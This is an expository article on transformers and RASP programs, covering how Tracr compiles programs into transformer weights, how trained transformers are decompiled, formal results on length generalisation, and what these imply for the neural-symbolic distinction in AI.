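# Compiled and decompiled transformers, and whether "neural" and "symbolic" are separate kinds of AI

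## Transformers, programs and the neural-symbolic divide

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. In nearly every transformer in use, the weights came from training, in which a computer started with random values and adjusted them a little at a time until the outputs were good. But a person can also write a short program and use software to calculate weights that make a transformer carry out that program.

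One way to sort a list of different numbers is to count, for each number, how many of the others are smaller, and then move the number to the position given by that count. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote this procedure in four lines of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do. Their software, also named Tracr, turned those four lines into the weights of a working transformer without any training.

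The same procedure therefore exists as a four-line program and as a set of matrices. A programmer can check the program in a few minutes. Someone who received only the matrices would see a small neural network, though an unusually tidy one with many zeros. Translation sometimes works in the other direction too. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, took small transformers that had learned their tasks from examples and recovered short, readable programs from some of them.

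For decades, AI researchers have relied on a distinction between "symbolic" AI, whose standard case is a program, and "neural" AI, whose standard case is a network. The two have a long history as rivals. The sorting transformer seems to belong to both, which makes the distinction awkward.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and often single letters or numbers in small experiments. It first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the sequence. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that token's position.

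The model then applies attention layers and MLP layers in alternation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the residual stream and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writes by adding its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, which makes it a kind of shared memory. The vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per possible token, and a language model uses these scores to predict the next token.

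Attention layers are the only place where information moves from one position to another. Each layer contains several *heads* that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a score for every position it may read from, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what it finds there. (In most language models a head may read only from its own position and earlier ones.) If the scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the weight on the first position is

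exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

and likewise for the others. This conversion has the name *softmax*.

Suppose three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, and the head at the third position computes the scores 2, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the average is 6.65 + 4.90 + 2.70 = 14.25. If the scores are instead 100, 100 and 0, the same formula gives weights of one half for the first two positions and zero, to more than forty decimal places, for the third, so the average is 15. In effect, the head now makes a yes-or-no choice about each position, reading the first two and ignoring the third. RASP makes this choice with a *selector*, a table of ones and zeros that records which positions each position reads from. A row of 1, 1, 0 applied to the same three values also gives 15.

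An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same function to the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With enough units between the two matrices, it can approximate practically any function of the vector. For example, it could write a 1 wherever the token is the letter "x" and a 0 everywhere else.

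Most transformers also use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the vector before it enters a layer. It matters little for a basic understanding of transformers, but it makes translating between transformers and programs harder. Tracr leaves it out of the transformers it builds, and Huang and colleagues have to replace it with a simpler operation before they can extract a program.

Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. Each round of training runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. The method requires the network to be a smooth function of its weights, so that a small change in a weight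 makes a small change in the output. Ordinary program code lacks this property because, for example, "less than" can't be changed gradually into "greater than".

This process does not specify how the network should do its task. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), also trained transformers on tasks for which they had written programs. Their sorting program needs two layers, yet transformers with a single layer learned to sort with an average test accuracy of 99 per cent. These networks seem to have used a different method, counting how often each possible token occurred in the whole list and working out the order from the counts. This is practical only because the set of possible tokens was limited. A transformer can therefore sort by following the written program or get nearly the same results some other way.

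### What "symbolic" and "neural" have meant

The classic statement of the symbolic view is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture (1975), *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of physically related symbols, such as symbols next to each other. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition further requires designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

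Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. They traced its roots to formal logic, where a rule applies to a sentence because of the sentence's form. For example, one may derive "p" from any sentence of the form "p and q", whatever p and q mean. A symbolic AI system in this tradition has separate, explicit structures and rules that a person could write down.

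The neural tradition is older than the lecture, and it began close to logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* starts its history in 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple neuron-like units could perform logical calculations. If two input units are each on (1) or off (0), an output unit that turns on when their sum exceeds 1.5 computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or". These networks somewhat resemble Tracr's transformers, because McCulloch and Pitts worked them out by reasoning rather than training.

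Frank Rosenblatt made learning central with his *perceptrons*, networks that adjusted their own weights in response to errors. He saw them as a radical departure from logic-based accounts of information processing. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both prominent on the symbolic side, showed that a perceptron without intermediate units cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If each input alone is enough to push the sum over the threshold, both together push it further over, so the unit turns on when it should stay off. Intermediate layers remove the problem, but Minsky and Papert guessed that nobody would find a way to train them. Their book contributed to neural network research losing its funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, and symbolic AI had little competition for more than a decade. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey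 Hinton and Ronald Williams published a training method that worked for intermediate layers, *backpropagation*, which is still the standard way to calculate the weight changes in gradient descent.

The revived movement was called *connectionism*. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) is one of its most careful statements. In a connectionist network, Smolensky wrote, the connection strengths "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". A symbolic model represents a concept with one symbol, while a network typically uses a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. Smolensky called the activities of single units *subsymbols*. The network computes with them numerically, and no rule refers to them individually. On this account, behavior that appears to follow a rule results from many soft numerical constraints acting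 together, so it will usually deviate from the rule somewhere.

The rivalry was partly about whether human reasoning resembles a digital computer running a program. The symbolic camp thought it did, and the more radical connectionists thought this had been a bad guess. The systems also had different practical strengths. A network with damaged connections or noisy input tends to get slightly worse, while a conventional program tends to fail outright. But programs handle exact rules easily, and critics doubted that networks could master them at all. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay from the period of the language model GPT-3, Browning and LeCun compare symbolic AI to the discrete tokens of logic and neural networks to the continuous functions of calculus. They say the dispute is about whether people must build the ability to manipulate symbols into a machine or whether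 the machine can learn it.

In an essay for *Interactive AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Ashok Goel argues that the two labels are misleading. In Goel's view, the symbolic school really cares about using prior knowledge in reasoning, while the connectionist school cares about learning from data. Goel adds that a connectionist may see no prior knowledge in an image-recognition network, while a symbolist looking at the same network sees knowledge in its layout and in the choice of input features.

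Goel's complaint seems right, because the words "neural" and "symbolic" each combine several properties that don't have to occur together. "Symbolic" has meant discrete, explicit and written by a person, while "neural" has meant continuous, distributed over many units and learned. The compiled sorting transformer is a network of matrix multiplications, but a person wrote its procedure and its internal states are close to discrete. Some of the transformers that Huang and colleagues studied learned entirely from examples, yet a short program reproduces nearly all of what they do.

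### Terms for moving between programs and networks

*Compiling* usually means translating a program that people can read into one that a machine can run. Here it means translating a program into the weights of a transformer, which is then called a *compiled transformer*. DeepMind's documentation for its compiler, Tracr, includes a three-line program that reverses a sequence. The user specifies the allowed tokens (1, 2 and 3) and the maximum length (5), and Tracr calculates the weights from the program, without gradient descent. Given 1, 2, 3, the resulting transformer returns 3, 2, 1.

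*Decompiling* does the reverse, translating a network's weights into a program that behaves the same way. Elhage and colleagues compare the general project of reverse-engineering transformers to recovering readable source code from a program's binary file. A program may give the same outputs as the network but compute them differently, as the two ways of sorting show, so researchers also ask whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the network computes its outputs.

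A *circuit* is a set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Before decompilation, reverse-engineering a network usually produced a circuit. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit usually holds only for inputs of a certain length and form, whereas a program specifies a method for inputs of every length.

*Superposition* is one reason weights are hard to read. It means storing more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Three features can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but measuring one feature then also picks up minus one half of each of the others. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Superposition is very useful in transformers because a single MLP layer typically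 has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. Tracr avoids the overlap by giving every variable of the program its own part of the stream, which requires a much larger vector.

An *interpreter* is a fixed mechanism that runs whatever program it receives as data. This is close to what Newell and Simon meant by interpretation. The compiled sorter's program is in its weights, so making it do something else means changing them. A transformer that works as an interpreter can run a different program without any change to its weights, because the program is part of its input.

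Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, define *length generalisation* as a model's ability to maintain its performance on sequences much longer than those it trained on. Transformers often lack this ability. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. A person who knows the method for addition can add numbers of either length, and so can a program that implements it. Many researchers therefore treat length generalisation as a sign that a network has learned something like a program, though it is only indirect evidence.

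### Two questions

The compiler Tracr shows that some programs have equivalent transformers, but this does not settle whether neural and symbolic AI are separate kinds of system or parts of a single range. The programs are mostly small ones for tasks like sorting and counting, and Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. The answer depends largely on which programs can be translated into transformers and which transformers can be translated into programs.

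The other question, a practical one, is whether *safety evidence* about one system tells us anything about another that behaves alike but differs in design. Safety evidence is any test, proof or finding that someone offers as a reason to think a system will not behave harmfully. A proof that the four-line program sorts correctly should carry over to the compiled transformer if the compiler is correct and the input stays within the maximum length. The proof does not apply to the one-layer network that learned to sort by counting, even if its outputs match the compiled transformer's on every test anyone has run. Tools for looking inside networks raise a similar difficulty. A tool that correctly identifies the procedure in a compiled transformer may depend on that model's unusual tidiness, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar.

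## RASP, a programming language for transformers

Programs in ordinary languages are hard to translate into transformers. A Python program can repeat a loop as many times as its input requires, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) has no such loops. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so Weiss and colleagues could treat a RASP program for a task as a sketch of a network that performs it.

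### The operations

Every value in RASP is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with a row and a column for each position. A program starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices`, which correspond to the starting vectors in the residual stream. For the input "hey", `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2.

*Elementwise functions* work on each position separately and represent MLP layers. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3. A program can keep the tokens at even positions and put dashes at the odd ones, which turns "hello" into "h-l-o". RASP allows any such function, even though the MLP needed to compute it may be enormous or very hard to train.

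`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and builds a selector by testing every key against every query. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "less than", the selector has one row for each query: `1 0 0`, `1 1 0` and `1 1 1`. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the selected positions in each row, so this selector turns 10, 20, 30 into 10, 15, 20. Together the two operations make up an attention head, in which `select` gives the attention pattern and `aggregate` takes the average.

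`selector_width` counts the ones in each row. An attention head can't do this directly because it computes averages, and the average of three ones is the same as the average of five. If the input begins with a special marker token, the head can attend to the marker along with the k selected positions and average a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The result is 1/(k + 1), and an MLP can recover k by inverting this number and subtracting 1. Without a marker, the calculation needs a second head.

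### Sorting 3, 1, 2

The four-line program for sorting a list of different numbers is:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target  = selector_width(smaller)
move    = select(target, indices, ==)
sorted  = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

The first line compares every number with every other. Each row below shows the comparisons for one number, with a 1 marking each number smaller than it. The last column shows the result of the second line.

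| | 3 | 1 | 2 | `target` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 belongs at position 2 (counting from 0). In the transformer, the head at the number 3 would give the marker, the 1 and the 2 a weight of 1/3 each. It would output 1/3, which the MLP would convert to 2.

The third line makes each position look for the number whose target is that position, and the fourth line fetches it.

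| | 3 (target 2) | 1 (target 0) | 2 (target 1) | `sorted` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **position 0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **position 1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **position 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Repeated numbers break this version. In the list 2, 1, 2, both 2s have target position 1, so no number goes to position 2 and `aggregate` fills in its default value of 0. Weiss and colleagues avoid this by also counting equal numbers that come earlier in the list, which sends the second 2 to position 2.

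The program also determines how many layers and heads the network needs. Each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than everything it depends on. The final move depends on the counts, so sorting takes two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues produced only this plan of layers and heads, and the compiler Tracr later generated the weights.

### What the programs predicted about trained transformers

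If a RASP program for a task needs two layers, a two-layer transformer should be able to learn that task. Weiss and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, training four transformers of the predicted size for each. The best transformer for each task scored above 99.5 per cent, except on listing tokens by frequency, where the best reached 96 per cent.

They also trained smaller networks to see whether the predicted size was really necessary. These are average test accuracies in per cent:

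| Task | Layers, heads in program | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are as frequent as this one | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Check brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
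| Check brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 |

The prediction works very well for reversing, where removing a layer ruins the network. It fails for sorting because the one-layer networks found the counting shortcut. The evidence from brackets is weak, and the program for two types of brackets also uses an operation that RASP lacks, which picks the best-scoring position. A RASP program shows that a certain size is enough, but a different method may work with a smaller network.

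The learned attention patterns matched the programs less often than the sizes did. They matched well for counting how often each token occurs in an input that begins with a marker, and partially for reversing. When reversing, the second-layer head attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as in the program, but the first-layer head, which should have attended equally to all positions to compute the length, gave more weight to the last one. The patterns didn't match in the other six cases.

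Weiss and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. On the three tasks they tried, including sorting, the networks learned patterns close to the program's and scored 99 per cent or more. So these networks could represent the written programs, but ordinary training usually led them to different solutions.

### Dialects with exact theorems

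RASP allows exact numbers and arbitrary functions, while real transformers round their numbers. To prove exactly what transformers can compute, researchers have restricted RASP until it matches a precisely defined type of transformer. They mostly study yes-or-no tasks in which the network decides whether a string belongs to a certain set of strings, called a *language*.

B-RASP allows only true and false as values. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that B-RASP programs recognise the same languages as transformers with *hard attention*, in which each head reads from the single position with the highest score. The result assumes that a head can look only to one side of its own position and that the network has no position encodings. The proof includes translations in both directions. A transformer can be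 translated into a program because every number inside the transformer comes from a finite set, so a fixed number of true-or-false variables can represent it.

The *star-free* languages are those that one can define from single letters by combining sets, joining strings end to end and taking complements, without an operation for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are the strings that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The strings with an even number of a's and no other letters do not, because checking them requires tracking whether the number of a's is odd or even. Which of these languages a transformer can recognise depends heavily on its design. If its heads may also read from their own position, it can no longer recognise the ab strings. Certain position encodings allow it to recognise the even strings.

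These results do not apply to the softmax attention of real language models. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), is closer to those models. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far where a condition holds, add and subtract counts, and compare them. For example, it can check whether brackets are balanced by testing that the string has as many closing as opening brackets, and that the closing brackets so far never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second at its third symbol. For the second test, the program counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. That count depends on other counts, so the program has depth 2.

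Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that a transformer with k layers can recognise a language if and only if a C-RASP program of depth k can. They assume softmax attention, heads that cannot look ahead, a marker at the start of the input and no position encodings. They also assume that the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. Without this exception, the attention weights would all round to zero on long enough inputs, because they get smaller as the input gets longer. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) adds that the residual stream is wide enough if it has about twice as many dimensions as the program has variables.

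This link between networks and programs is unusually strong because it covers every transformer of this type, however its weights were set. But the theorem guarantees only that a program exists, and that program could be far too long for anyone to read.

The theorem also predicts training results. Yang and colleagues studied strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. They proved that recognising more blocks takes more depth, and that k layers are enough to predict the possible next symbols in strings with k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. In their experiments, one-layer transformers scored 100 per cent with three blocks and 22 per cent with four. Two-layer transformers scored 100 per cent with four and 51 per cent with five. The pattern weakened in the deepest networks, where ten layers reached only 62 per cent on twelve blocks, although ten layers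 are enough in theory.

B-RASP and C-RASP can each do things the other can't. C-RASP can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but B-RASP can't, because this property is not star-free. C-RASP can't check whether the last letter other than e is a b, which B-RASP does by attending to the nearest position without an e. Trained transformers do the first task easily but are unreliable on the second, so C-RASP seems to be the better guide to real transformers.

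### Short programs and longer inputs

A transformer may not learn every program it can represent. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, designed RASP-L to contain only programs that transformers learn easily. Its numbers are small integers, and each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on them, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues doubted that a network trained on inputs of length 20 could learn this kind of arithmetic well enough to handle inputs of length 50.

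They conjectured that a transformer is likely to show length generalisation on a task if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do it too.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them while failing on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues suggested that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data, but did not claim that the trained weights resemble that program.

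They found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. Transformers generalised well on all four. For example, transformers trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. The researchers could not find short programs for addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) or copying sequences with repeated tokens, and the transformers failed to generalise on these.

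This is good evidence, but failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. A better test is to change a task so that it has a short program and see whether generalisation improves. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits in addition problems, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first. Once training included numbers of more than 40 digits, most networks could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. For parity, they let the network write down a running answer after each 1. All networks trained on inputs of up to 40 digits then gave perfect answers on 50-digit inputs. On the most-frequent-token task, however, writing down intermediate steps made a simple program more complicated, and performance got worse.

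Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) report an apparent counterexample in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*. They trained transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, and to reverse the strings. All three tasks have very short RASP programs, yet the networks failed as soon as inputs were longer than those in training. In copying and swapping, the networks stopped too early, but the output they produced before stopping was mostly correct.

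It probably doesn't refute the conjecture, because the training strings weren't very diverse in length (21 to 30 letters, or 31 to 40). The networks also wrote their answers one letter at a time. The one-line program for copying leaves each letter where it is, but a network that writes a new copy has to find its place in a string full of repeats, and no short RASP-L program is known for that version of copying.

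### A formal version of the conjecture

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lies outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with C-RASP and proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised kind of training. (This is a different paper from the decompilation study by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues.)

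For each length n, the idealised training picks one of the simplest transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2. Simplicity is measured by a score that includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. If one fixed, transformer-like model can do the task at every length, using position only through repeating patterns or short distances, then for every n beyond some length N₀, any transformer picked this way is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it was fitted on. Every C-RASP program translates into such a model, so the guarantee holds for any task that has a C-RASP program.

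The proof works because a limit on the score leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each incorrect algorithm makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

The framework can also show that a model cannot do a task. In any of these fixed models, all the information passing from the first half of an input to the second fits into a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Copying an arbitrary string of N letters takes about N bits, so none of these models can do it.

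Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then giving them inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Results on eight algorithmic tasks agreed with the theory. They also tested 17 languages that are easy for simple machines with a fixed amount of memory. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these, some of them using the extra position operations, and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 languages but not on the other four.

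This is probably the best evidence for the conjecture, but it depends on idealised learning. Real training uses a sample of the possible inputs and may not find the simplest network that fits them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C*-RASP, whose guarantees also cover a growing vocabulary but still depend on idealised learning.

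### How long is long enough?

The theorem does not give the size of N₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even at depth 2. With such an algorithm, one could check whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. But C-RASP programs can encode equations over the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution.

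The result is better for transformers that round everywhere, including inside attention. They match a smaller dialect, C-RASP₊, which can compare a weighted sum of counts with a fixed number but cannot subtract one count from another. For these transformers, the necessary training length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and it is exponential in the worst case.

Parity shows why program size matters. C-RASP has no program for parity in general, but it has one for strings with at most 50 a's, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. The simple form of the conjecture therefore predicts that transformers will generalise on this task, but they don't.

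Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the size of the program, which has 26 cases. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size, both for C-RASP₊ and for C-RASP programs without nested counts. Checking for more than 50 a's takes only one comparison, and the size of that program grows with the number of digits in "50". Transformers generalised almost perfectly on this kind of task. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the theorem gives only an upper limit and doesn't prove that limited parity needs that many examples.

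*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls C-RASP too broad for bounds of this kind and focuses on transformers that round everywhere. That class seems too narrow to describe what transformers learn, since a transformer in it can't check whether a string of arbitrary length has more a's than b's, a task on which trained transformers generalise well. It is still unknown whether some natural class between the two has practical bounds.

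## Compiling a program into transformer weights

A RASP program determines how many layers and heads a network needs, but not the numbers in its matrices. A patient person can work these out by hand, and Yang, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect recipes for doing so, such as ways to do arithmetic with an MLP layer. The compiler Tracr does the work automatically. Lindner and colleagues explain it with a three-line program:

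```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position, the program computes the fraction of tokens up to and including the current one that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

### Tracr's six steps

Tracr first traces the program to build a graph of the dependencies between its variables. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

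The second step lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the allowed tokens and the maximum length in advance. With the tokens x and y and at most three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr needs this list because by default it stores a variable in *one-hot* form, with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0. If the programmer marks a variable as numerical, Tracr instead stores its value as a number in a single dimension.

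Tracr uses simple rules to find the values each variable in a program can take. These rules never miss a possible value but sometimes include impossible ones. For example, the compiled sorter for up to five different numbers reserves six dimensions for a number's target position, although such a list has only five positions.

In the third step, Tracr translates each node of the graph separately. Elementwise functions become MLP blocks. For one-hot variables, the block is a lookup table. For numerical variables, the block divides the possible inputs into small ranges and gives one output for each range.

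Tracr compiles a `select` and its `aggregate` into an attention head with two matrices. One scores each pair of positions. The other determines what the head takes from the positions it reads and where in the residual stream it writes the result. For `prevs`, the score is 1 if the key's index is no larger than the query's, and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, which makes softmax behave almost exactly like a selector.

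A selector may also have a row with no ones, but softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head still has to read from somewhere. Tracr solves this with a marker token at the start of every input. In an ordinary head, the marker's score is 50. If the head selects any other position, that position scores 100 and the marker gets practically no weight. If it selects none, the other scores are all 0 and the marker gets nearly all the weight. For `selector_width`, where the head has to read the marker along with the selected positions, Tracr raises the marker's score to 100.

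The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Each block has to come after the blocks it depends on, and attention and MLP layers have to alternate. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this, which produce a correct network but sometimes a deeper one than necessary. Blocks that don't depend on each other can share a layer. For example, a program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets uses `frac_prevs` twice, but it needs no more layers than a single use would, because neither fraction depends on the other.

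Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. It reserves these dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses the variable.

Until this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension of the residual stream has a label, such as `tokens:x` or `is_x`. A head in Craft can read `is_x` and write `frac_prevs` without reference to rows and columns. Lindner and colleagues compare RASP to an ordinary programming language, Craft to assembly language and the weights to machine code. The sixth step turns the Craft model into plain matrices shaped for a particular transformer implementation. To support a different implementation, a programmer need only rewrite this step.

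### The example, layer by layer

Lindner and colleagues compiled `frac_prevs` for the tokens a, b, c and x. The resulting residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input:

- six for the token (a, b, c, x, the marker, and a padding token)
- five for the position
- one that always holds a 1, which the MLP layers use when they need to add a constant

The other two dimensions hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, both as numbers. At the start, the vector at the letter a has a 1 in each of `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and the constant dimension, and a 0 in the other 11.

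The network has four layers. Two of them do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, while this program needs an MLP layer first and an attention layer second.

| | marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention 1** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **MLP 1** writes `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Attention 2** writes `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
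| **MLP 2** | – | – | – | – | – |

At the letter c, the head in the second attention layer gives a score of 100 to the first x, to a and to c itself. The last x gets 0 because it comes later, and the marker gets 50. After softmax, those three positions have weights of 1/3 each, and the other two have weights of almost 0. The head averages `is_x` over the three positions and writes the result, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, into the `frac_prevs` dimension. The output matrix then reads only that dimension.

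Anyone with the list of labels can follow the whole calculation by looking at the 14 numbers at each position.

### Compressing the compiled model

To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the models' residual stream. The compressed network stores a smaller number of values, d, at each position instead of the original 14. A single added matrix expands them to 14 whenever a layer reads them, and shrinks the layer's result back to d whenever it writes. Gradient descent adjusted only this matrix, leaving the compiled weights fixed. Training equally penalised wrong outputs and differences between the compressed and original models after each layer.

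The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues looked closely at a version with 8 dimensions, where they could check what had happened to each of the original variables:

- `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the calculation needs, mostly kept separate dimensions.
- The dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the program only has to know whether a token is "x".
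- The position dimensions, only one of which is active at a time, went into superposition.
- `is_x` and `tokens:x` shared part of their space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones in this way. The experiment therefore supports the idea that superposition depends on what the network's task requires.

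Compression only partly preserved the sorting program. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its internal states differed clearly from the original's. Lindner and colleagues measured this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average across layers stayed around 0.8, although the training had explicitly rewarded similarity.

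Most of the difference came from `target_pos`, the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The original model stores it in one-hot form, but the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The compressed model probably still calculates the target positions and then moves the numbers there, so in a loose sense it runs the same program. But a researcher who looked for `target_pos` in the compiler's one-hot form would not find it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of compression as largely unfaithful to the original program.

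Compression is a problem for the main use of compiled models, testing interpretability tools against a known answer. Without compression, the answer is exact enough to distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. For instance, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two compiled programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks the pair with a joint rule, and the other combines two separate checks. Their outputs agreed at all 98 positions tested.

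### What Tracr can't do

Tracr's transformers omit layer normalisation because it would change the numbers stored in their vectors. If a layer rescaled the vector at the letter c before reading it, the 1/3 would change by an amount that depends on everything else in the vector.

Tracr also lacks RASP's ability to combine selectors freely with "and" and "or". Suppose a head should read equally from every position that meets condition A or condition B. Adding the two sets of scores doesn't work, because a position gets 200 if it meets both conditions, 100 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. Softmax then gives practically all the weight to positions that meet both. Adding the scores does work for "and" if the marker's score is 150, but the result can't be part of a larger expression.

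Lindner and colleagues proved that if two selectors compare variables in separate parts of the residual stream, no single attention head can compute the "or" of the selectors, except for some very limited kinds of selectors. A programmer can get around this by merging the variables into one that has a value for every pair of their values. But merging two variables with 10 possible values each produces one with 100, which needs 100 dimensions.

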